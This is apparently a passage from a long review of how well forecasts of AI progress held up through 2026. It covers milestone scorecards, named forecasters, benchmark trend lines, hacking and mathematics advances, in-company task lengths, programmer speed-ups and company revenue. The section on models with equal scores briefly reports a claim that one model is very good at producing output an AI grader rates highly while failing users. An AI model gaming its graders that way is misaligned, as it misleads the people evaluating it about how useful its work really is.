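| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
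| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper that a top journal would accept | Unclear |

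The results for the party, the video and the paper are still open. If the other seven results stay as they are, Cotra's Brier score will be between 0.04 and 0.22, so even the worst case beats the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. The result for the paper may depend on the meaning of one word. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked results, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not yet explain their work well enough to write it up. She was thinking mostly of the mathematics when she wrote the forecast, and feels that AI has beaten it "in spirit".

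She judges that AI is reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. In January, several people whose views she respects had told her the same forecasts were probably too bullish. She also warns that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. That may be why AI advanced so far in mathematics, while nobody seems to have had an agent organize a wedding. Two AI models did much of the searching and scoring for her, and they disagreed about the party and, at first, about the video.

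### Stated confidence

Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) attaches a probability to every prediction, and a few can already be scored. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter, gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their revenue targets for the year, $30 billion and $15 billion respectively. Anthropic looks certain to meet its target, since the $65 billion annual rate Todd gives for September amounts to more than $15 billion in a single quarter. OpenAI's result depends on the full year's revenue. Lee also gave a 90% chance that American output would grow by no more than 3.5% in the year to the third quarter. Todd's review offers limited support for this prediction, since it found no large effect of AI on growth by October.

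The least certain of the three predictions was Kai Williams's, which gave a 55% chance that the 50% time horizon would reach 20 hours. He expected the faster trend, with a doubling every five months, to continue, which would have led to about 25 hours by the end of the year. Indirect estimates for newer models suggest that he was right, but METR has no measurement that could confirm it. If all three predictions come true, their Brier score will be 0.08, which is good, but two of the three were fairly safe. Other predictions on the list are too vague to score. For example, a law professor gave a 70% chance that the "legal free-for-all" around AI would be "definitively over", and fair-minded judges could easily disagree about whether it is.

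A stated probability helps only if the forecaster is honest about uncertainty. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, checked this before any results were in. He had asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and wanted a 90% interval for each answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, at least half of the intervals will miss whatever the outcome, whereas only about a tenth would miss if respondents were well calibrated. He found the same overconfidence on all 30 questions.

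The AI Digest's respondents were much better calibrated than Carlini's readers, but they were forecasting only a year ahead rather than at least two. People often fail to widen their intervals enough when they forecast further ahead.

### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, publishes predictions every year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. The count is so high because about half of the 17, listed in Marcus (2025), *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, are "no change" forecasts. They predict that things such as hallucinations, reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits or modest profits will continue, but give no rates. A model that makes half as many errors as last year's still makes errors, so a prediction that errors will continue comes true whether progress is fast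 or slow.

Marcus made one riskier prediction, about a list of difficult tasks on which he had a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, and he was right, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. He was also right, contrary to Musk, that 2025 would not bring human-level AI.

Marcus's count leaves out eight predictions that he made with less confidence. One was that 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies start to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. His worst miss, which was not on the list, was calling Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

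For 2026, Marcus predicted that AI would become an election issue for the first time in the American midterms. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* confirms that opposition to data centers became a campaign issue. He also predicted that people would look back on 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble, but allowed that valuations "may go up before they fall", so neither a rise nor a fall during 2026 would contradict his prediction.

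Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and another sceptic, has a better method. In 2018 he attached dates to a long list of predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space flight, and promised to score them every year for 32 years. He has done so for eight years so far. His five newer predictions, from 2025, cover the next ten years without specific dates, so nobody can score them year by year.

### Which forecasts people remember

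The State of AI Report has the longest record of one-year forecasts about AI. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes it each autumn with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. State of AI Report (2026) grades its own 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. The predictions have no stated probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether 48% is good. It would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The report argues that most of its predictions were of unlikely events.

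The one-year forecasts were least accurate on investment and geopolitics, where they scored 38%, compared with 63% on research and 75% on products and companies. Each category had four predictions, and partial hits earned half credit. Many of the missed predictions got the direction right but the date wrong. For example, a 2018 prediction that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade dispute between the United States and China counted as a miss in 2019 but had come true by 2022.

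In the latest round, only two of ten predictions were full hits, compared with 31 of 59 in earlier rounds. If the old hit rate still applied, the chance of two or fewer hits would be about 4%. Five of the other eight were partial hits, and if partial hits in all rounds count as half, the drop is much smaller, from 59% to 45%. The forecasters themselves decide what counts as partial, and they advise readers to treat those verdicts with suspicion. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, an outsider's grading of an earlier set, also marked the predictions about humanoid robots and Apple as wrong, which suggests that the forecasters' grading is reasonably honest.

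Benaich (2026) introduces *The State of AI Report 2026* by recalling three past predictions, all of them correct. He links them to the practice of grading every prediction, but most people will never look at the scorecard, and a reader who sees only the introduction would guess a hit rate well above the actual 48%.

Forecasters can also look worse when other people choose which forecasts to assess. *2025 in AI predictions* judges twelve forecasts about 2025 and finds one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Nearly all the false ones expected too much progress. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and the best model scored about 37%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which seems to have been about nine months too early. Todd looked at much of the same period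 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The two findings are compatible because Todd mostly compared the medians of large groups, while the twelve forecasts were striking enough for someone to write down. *2025 in AI predictions* notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

Interests can bias both the forecasts and the grading. Amodei gains if investors and customers believe that progress is fast and that his earlier predictions came true. Benaich invests in AI companies, and Marcus's reputation depends on the weaknesses of language models. Redwood Research therefore gives little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks about Anthropic's code but trusts precise statements in the company's technical reports, where more people check the wording. It also worries that criticism like its own will discourage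 executives from making specific predictions. It wants them to make more predictions for the next three to 12 months, such as which software tasks AI will do without help, worded clearly enough for outsiders to grade.

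## Advances that the trends did not specify

People remember the last two years of AI progress mainly for a few specific advances: models that reason before they answer, agents that write whole programs, a model unusually good at hacking, and proofs of famous open problems. A trend line can't show in advance what such advances will be. It might still have given the right direction, rate or date, so each case needs to be compared with what people forecast beforehand.

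These cases are famous because they surprised people, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasts fail. Suppose a forecaster follows 20 fields and gives a perfectly calibrated 90% interval for each. About two results a year should still fall outside their intervals, and if the fields are independent, the chance of at least one surprise is 88%. People then discuss the surprise and forget the other fields.

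### Reasoning models in late 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI fits separate trend lines to the record-setting non-reasoning models, which gained about 6 points a year on its overall index, and to the reasoning models, which have gained about 14. The non-reasoning trend reaches 134 in mid-December 2024, with a 90% interval from 129 to 139. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored 143, which put it more than a year ahead of that trend. Extending the older trend would therefore have correctly predicted improvement but underestimated its rate.

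The technique was partly foreseeable. In July 2022, Steinhardt's group counted better ways of choosing among a model's answers, which is one way of using more computation on each question, as an improvement already in sight. But researchers always have many promising ideas, and few turn out to matter this much. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the gain from reasoning models is comparable, on at least some benchmarks, to the gain from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models.

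Someone who had foreseen the technique would still have had to guess where it would work. Epoch AI found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times steeper on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those companies have been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a modest acceleration.

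The date of the change is still uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the overall index sped up in April 2024, months before anyone could use a reasoning model, while METR's time horizon sped up in October. One possible reason for the earlier date is that the fitted trend line can change slope but cannot jump, so it has to start rising before a sudden increase in the data.

### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

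Agents became useful more suddenly than expected, though one forecast of their measured ability was good. Extending the faster of METR's two trends from March 2025 gave almost exactly the time horizon reached that December. Amodei also predicted in March that AI would soon write nearly all code. This was premature for the industry, but by January 2026 some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing any code themselves.

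In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), who study AI progress full time, wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Over a year, this raises the expected growth in the time horizon from 4.5-fold to 8-fold for Kokotajlo and 6.3-fold for Lifland.

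Kokotajlo also made a change that he could not have derived from a trend line. He had thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years before a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the requirement to one year. Over three months, his median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

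Steady improvement can cause this kind of abrupt change. Suppose a job takes a programmer an hour, checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and a failed attempt leaves the whole job still to do. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the average job takes 62 minutes, so there is little reason to use it. At 50% the job takes 50 minutes, and at 80% it takes 32. To predict the change a year ahead, a forecaster would have needed to know both the success rate and how long checking takes, which varies with the programmer and the program.

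A record of actual work also shows a large change. Epoch AI reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code requiring very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% one year later. But Codex is a single project at a company that builds the models, and its programmers probably adopted agents earlier than most.

### Mythos and hacking

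Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software before similar hacking abilities became common. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead. If the best model in April 2025 was on that trend, the following year brought about 19 months of progress in hacking at the trend's pace.

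The only warning came from the AI Digest's survey for 2025. Of its four percentage scores, the score on Cybench, the hacking test, exceeded the median forecast by the most. Anyone who checked the results in January 2026 could have concluded that hacking ability was rising faster than people expected. But that was only three months before Mythos, and the results didn't show which company would make the next advance.

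A forecast of a jump in "cyber ability" would also have been too broad. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos was clearly much better at writing exploits. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts on the harder of two simulated networks run by the UK AI Security Institute, and no other model had done so.

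The evidence on AI's ability to find software flaws is mixed. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so much of the rise may have come from more searching. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor vulnerability.

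Outsiders took two months to roughly agree on the size of the advance. *How good is Mythos?* had judged the model tied with GPT-5.5 on every evaluation then available. Epoch AI attributes this result to nearly saturated benchmarks and to evaluators having tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. So a question written in 2025 about "the best model's hacking ability in April 2026" could have had two defensible answers.

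### The dispute over the time-horizon chart

Mythos also caused a dispute about AI progress in general. The Decoder reported that METR estimated Mythos's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" METR's chart because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers only software, that a 50% success rate is a low standard, and that a graph by Ramez Naam showed Mythos close to the trend on Epoch's broader index.

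Marcus was right that METR's tasks could still measure performance at higher success rates, since the best 80% time horizon in April was only about three hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had estimated 5.5 hours for Mythos at 80% success. If the three-hour result belongs to Mythos, as seems likely, that estimate was nearly double the measured value.

Anthropic's own index gave a very different impression from Naam's graph. Anthropic found that its models' rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on when it assumed the change began. A late starting point leaves very few models from which to estimate the new slope, and Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place Mythos precisely. Todd described the jump as about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader pointed out in a comment on his post that Naam had used the same scores,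 converted to Epoch's scale for comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models.

Both impressions can be correct, because Anthropic's overall scores had been behind the industry's best. On Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in early February, when the industry's trend line was at 157.1. By 7 April the line had reached 159.5. A model exactly on the line at that point would not have been unusual for the industry, but it would have raised Anthropic's score by 4.5 points in two months, a gain that normally takes almost four months. Naam's placement of Mythos is only approximate, because Epoch's data include no score for it and Anthropic warns that its own figures are not directly comparable with public ones.

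The cause of the advance would have been even harder to forecast than its size. Anthropic says the gains it can identify came from human research, but it keeps the details confidential, so outsiders still cannot name the technique.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd recalls that their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of those problems in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of less famous ones by October. In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since shortened the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

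Forecasts of mathematics scores depended heavily on the starting point. The best FrontierMath score rose between November 2024 and the end of 2025, with a jump when o3 came out. A forecaster who expected the whole gain, measured in log-odds, to repeat in 2026 would have predicted 96% for the end of that year. One who expected only the gain after o3 to repeat would have predicted 60%. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, so including the jump would have produced the better forecast, though many careful forecasters would have left it out as a one-off.

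Neither calculation could show whether models would solve problems that nobody had solved. Todd's doubts about new insights were reasonable, since no benchmark with an answer key can test directly for such insights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier for a model that had already helped to solve long-open problems.

A few people, including Eric Schmidt, expected this. Another forecaster had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That did not happen in 2025, so the forecast has a squared error of 0.36. Todd's 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027 has a squared error of 0.86. The 60% forecast therefore scored better, even though squared error ignores near misses on dates. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts had different deadlines.

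### The overall index during these surprises

The table compares models from each period with Epoch AI's trend lines. It compares o1 with the line for older, non-reasoning models and the other models with the line for reasoning models.

| Model | Release | Overall index | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | +8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
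| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | About 166 | About 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 | +6 |

The reasoning models were a surprise on the overall index as well, but the coding agents were not. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the time horizon but scored no higher overall than GPT-5 had in August. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models have usually been better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall scores suggest, though the gap in mathematics may be closing.

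GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile, with Epoch AI scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but three points higher for software. Astra's mathematics score was only four points above its overall score, which equals between three and four months of progress at the usual rate. A gap that small would not have suggested that problems open for generations were about to be solved.

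The overall index closely followed its earlier trend. A line through the record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5, in August 2025, rises 14.0 points a year and gives 162.0 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. The calculation uses Epoch's current estimates of the old scores, which differ slightly from those available in 2025, but an error of half a point after ten months is still small. The same forecast would not have helped predict whether hacking, coding or mathematics would advance most.

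A broad average smooths out such differences by design. If hacking tests made up a tenth of an index, a seven-month lead in hacking alone would put the whole index only about three weeks ahead. So Naam's graph could be exactly right even if there had been a large advance in hacking.

The index did jump in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Fable 5.2, about five months ahead of the trend line and at the upper edge of the trend's 90% interval. That fits the faster improvement Anthropic had reported in its own models in April. But the jump came two months after AI had solved its first Millennium Prize problem, too late to serve as a warning.

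### Advances that came late

Forecasters also expected some advances that did not arrive on time, such as a much larger training run in 2025. That was the possible exception among *AI 2027*'s mostly accurate predictions about computing power. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 even used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which was less than six months older, so a forecast of a big gain from a big training run would have been wrong only about the technique.

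In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5. A year later OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra partly to large investments in pretraining, which is consistent with the prediction but does not confirm it.

Many people also expected ordinary users to hand their shopping, bookings and forms to agents in 2025. Test scores gave this view some support, since the best result on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, beat the median forecast in the AI Digest survey. But Mowshowitz's description of buying through agents as rising rapidly came in late November 2026. In the same post, he reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and called AI models "remarkably bad" at writing.

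## Forecasts of usefulness, use and revenue

A company can correctly forecast next year's benchmark scores and still not know how much work the models will do for it. Until September 2026, there was little data for checking how closely benchmark scores are connected to the amount of work models do. OpenAI then began publishing how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them, and Google released a chart of similar data in October.

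### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He found that, at 80% success, models can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The rule of thumb that converts index scores into time horizons gives about six hours and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

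A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real task lengths doubled every four months, they would reach the benchmark-based value 20 months late. A forecast of growth could still be right. But Naam says the gap is widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. Google's chart covers only one period, so the evidence about growth comes from OpenAI alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI automates some parts of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it as a whole.

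OpenAI sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The first two rows of the table show the success rates OpenAI reported in November. The other two rows come from a straight line through each month's two rates, with success in log-odds and task length on a logarithmic scale.

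| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Task length should double with every five points, so seven months of that growth should have multiplied it by 3.8. Measured in doublings, task length at a 50% success rate grew almost three-quarters as fast as the index implies, and task length at an 80% success rate grew only a fifth as fast. Naam's complaint about growth is therefore much stronger at the 80% standard he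 uses than at 50%.

The 80% figures in the table are also fragile because they lie far outside the range of the two groups of tasks. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the implied 80% length would have been 17 minutes in March and slightly shorter in October. Naam had OpenAI's monthly data, which are a better basis than two points, but four months is still a very short record.

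In OpenAI's October figures, the 50% length is about eight times the 80% length, compared with four to six times in METR's tests. One likely reason is that success at OpenAI depends heavily on the kind of work as well as its length. Agents' success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% on launching them, and 25% on writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

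Failures unrelated to task length affect the 80% length more than the 50% length. Suppose that 10% of requests are too ambiguous for anyone to fulfil. An agent then has to succeed at 89% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. With a curve as flat as October's, this divides the 80% length by almost three and the 50% length by only 1.4. If 20% of requests were impossible, no task would be short enough for an agent to succeed 80% of the time. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his conclusions much.

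### How much of the gap is real

Much of the difference in length may come from whose working time is measured. METR's times come from people who are new to the code, and the code's maintainers can be much faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a tenfold correction would explain about two-thirds of the gap, measured in doublings, and leave a gap of more than threefold. Naam accepts a correction of about that size.

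The tasks differ too. Several critics, including Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, object that METR's tasks are unrealistic. But in tests by Kwa and colleagues, models succeeded less often on messier tasks without improving more slowly on them. Messiness could therefore explain shorter task lengths inside companies, but not slower growth in those lengths.

The slow growth has two possible explanations. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, and its September report found that they were handing over longer and higher-level work. If people always delegated tasks that the agents could do about half the time, the success rate would stay at about half however fast the agents improved. Some sessions also probably used older models. In August, for example, OpenAI restricted its new model Astra to higher-security research environments.

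The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. The six- and nine-hour figures come from converting index scores, whereas the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured by April was about three hours. Some of the 33-fold gap may therefore be an error in that conversion.

Together, these objections could account for most of the difference in length. They explain why growth in real work might look slower than it was, but they are not evidence that it matched the benchmarks. A forecaster who correctly predicts next year's index score should therefore not convert it directly into hours of unsupervised work.

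### Models with equal scores

Epoch AI tested the connection more directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Even an exact forecast of both index scores would have given no reason to expect this 17-point difference.

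Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own results would not have fixed these weaknesses. The test covers one organization's work, and another employer might rank the two models differently.

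Users' impressions support this. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the two models also tie at 62 on another index when Fable runs below its maximum setting, but that feedback on Astra has been mostly negative. He says Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right about the grader, the high scores and the users' disappointment could have the same cause. His evidence is comments from people who chose to post them.

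Google had a similar dispute before it released Gemini 4. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* cites people with access to the model who said it did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it, especially for some coding. Google denied that the model was underperforming, and an employee familiar with its development said rigorous tests had found no such weakness on messy code.

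METR has begun to test judgment as well as checkable work. In the November study by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects these results to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks need checkable answers too, so evaluators can most easily measure the same abilities that companies can most easily train.

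### How much faster programmers work

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR found that developers mispredicted how AI would affect their own speed. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they spent by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterward, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

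This forecast had a lead time of weeks and concerned tools that already existed, yet it got even the direction of the effect wrong. The result applies to experts working on code they know well, who have the least to gain from help. But if people can't tell whether AI sped them up last month, their impressions are poor evidence for a forecast about next year.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these numbers are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Lifland and colleagues list much higher estimates from about the same time. Anthropic employees' estimates in an April survey had a geometric mean of fourfold. Kokotajlo estimated twofold in August, and he treats METR's 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

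A forecast depends as much on the starting value as on the rate of growth. Lifland and colleagues assume that the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially, and Kokotajlo estimates that it doubles every five months. The table shows what the speed-up would be after a year at that rate, for four starting values.

| Source of the starting value | Speed-up at the start | Speed-up a year later |
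|---|---|---|
| METR, low result | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| METR, high result | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 2 | 6.3 |
| Survey of Anthropic employees | 4 | 17 |

The rate is uncertain too. Answers in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues use a doubling time of 3.5 months instead, because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. They suspect that employees exaggerate the effect but point out that a constant bias would not create a rising trend. That is a reasonable argument for trusting the trend, but nobody can score a forecast of the effect's size until people agree on how to measure it.

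### Revenue in 2026

Revenue seems to avoid these problems because customers pay only for what they find useful. Lifland and colleagues use it as one of three ways to forecast when AI will automate coding. The median respondent to the AI Digest's survey predicted only about half the revenue that leading companies reached by the end of 2025, and forecasts for 2026 also looked too low at first.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. According to a count Todd cites, they had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of only $38 billion in September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

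News outlets widely reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI in September, but Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that this number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $30, the model's developer can report either $100 of revenue and a cost of $30, or $70 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Counting partner sales in full made OpenAI's revenue figure 40% higher, a difference larger than many forecasting errors.

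The two companies' published totals therefore can't simply be added. OpenAI's lower figure and Anthropic's September figure add up to $115 billion, or $135 billion if partner sales are counted in full for both. Leaving out the partners' share for both would bring the total below $90 billion only if it reduced Anthropic's revenue by more than 38%. It reduced OpenAI's by 29%, so the superforecasters' number was probably too low on any definition.

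The superforecasters' forecast may still turn out to be more accurate than some higher ones. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although the company says it is growing rapidly. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of the year was $225 billion, which he says might be too high. If his forecast covers the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, it will be proportionally closer than the superforecasters' only if their combined revenue passes about $142 billion. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to reach about $92 billion.

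Revenue for a whole calendar year is easier to predict than the rate in its last month, because most of the total is known before the year ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. At the November rate, the fourth quarter would add $12.5 billion. OpenAI would then have needed only $7.5 billion in the first half to meet its $30 billion target for the year, and it had taken in more than $3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Timothy Lee gave an 80% chance that both companies would meet their targets, and they almost certainly will.

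### Customers' decisions

Forecasts of how much work people do with AI were also too low, though by less than many forecasts of AI capabilities. Most of the LEAP panel expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the measured share was 5.7%. Todd's forecast of 12% by 2027 would require the share to roughly double. Some of the uncertainty comes from what counts as use. An accountant preparing a tax return has had AI assistance whether they ask a chatbot one question or let an agent prepare the whole return.

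Models can improve for a long time before their use changes. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why people still write their own emails when models can do many tasks that take an hour. One answer is that models fail at half of those attempts. The essay estimates that requiring much higher reliability shortens a time horizon of one hour to under six minutes. Steady gains may therefore have little effect on use until agents become reliable enough for a particular job, as may have happened with coding agents in the winter of 2025–26.

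Use can also grow much faster than ability. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of agents' work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Use rose almost fourfold in two months, while the success rate on tasks of two to four hours took seven months to double. In a survey of 101 members of the research organization, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents can be very valuable even when they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. OpenAI also found that use grew faster among its researchers than among its other teams. Everyone there could presumably use much the same models, so some of the difference must have come from the work or from people's choices.

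AI companies' revenue records are too short to show how quickly their growth slows. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* applies a pattern seen in ordinary software companies, whose growth rates fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. OpenAI grew by 200–300% in 2025, so the rule predicted growth of roughly 70–130% in 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $20 billion to $50 billion in eleven months, an increase of about 150% and slightly more than predicted.

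Anthropic had grown by around 800%, and the same rule predicted that its revenue would multiply by 1.9 to 3.2 over the year. It actually multiplied by at least six in about nine months. Both companies were selling rapidly improving models, and even a perfect forecast of the capability index would not have shown which company customers would choose.
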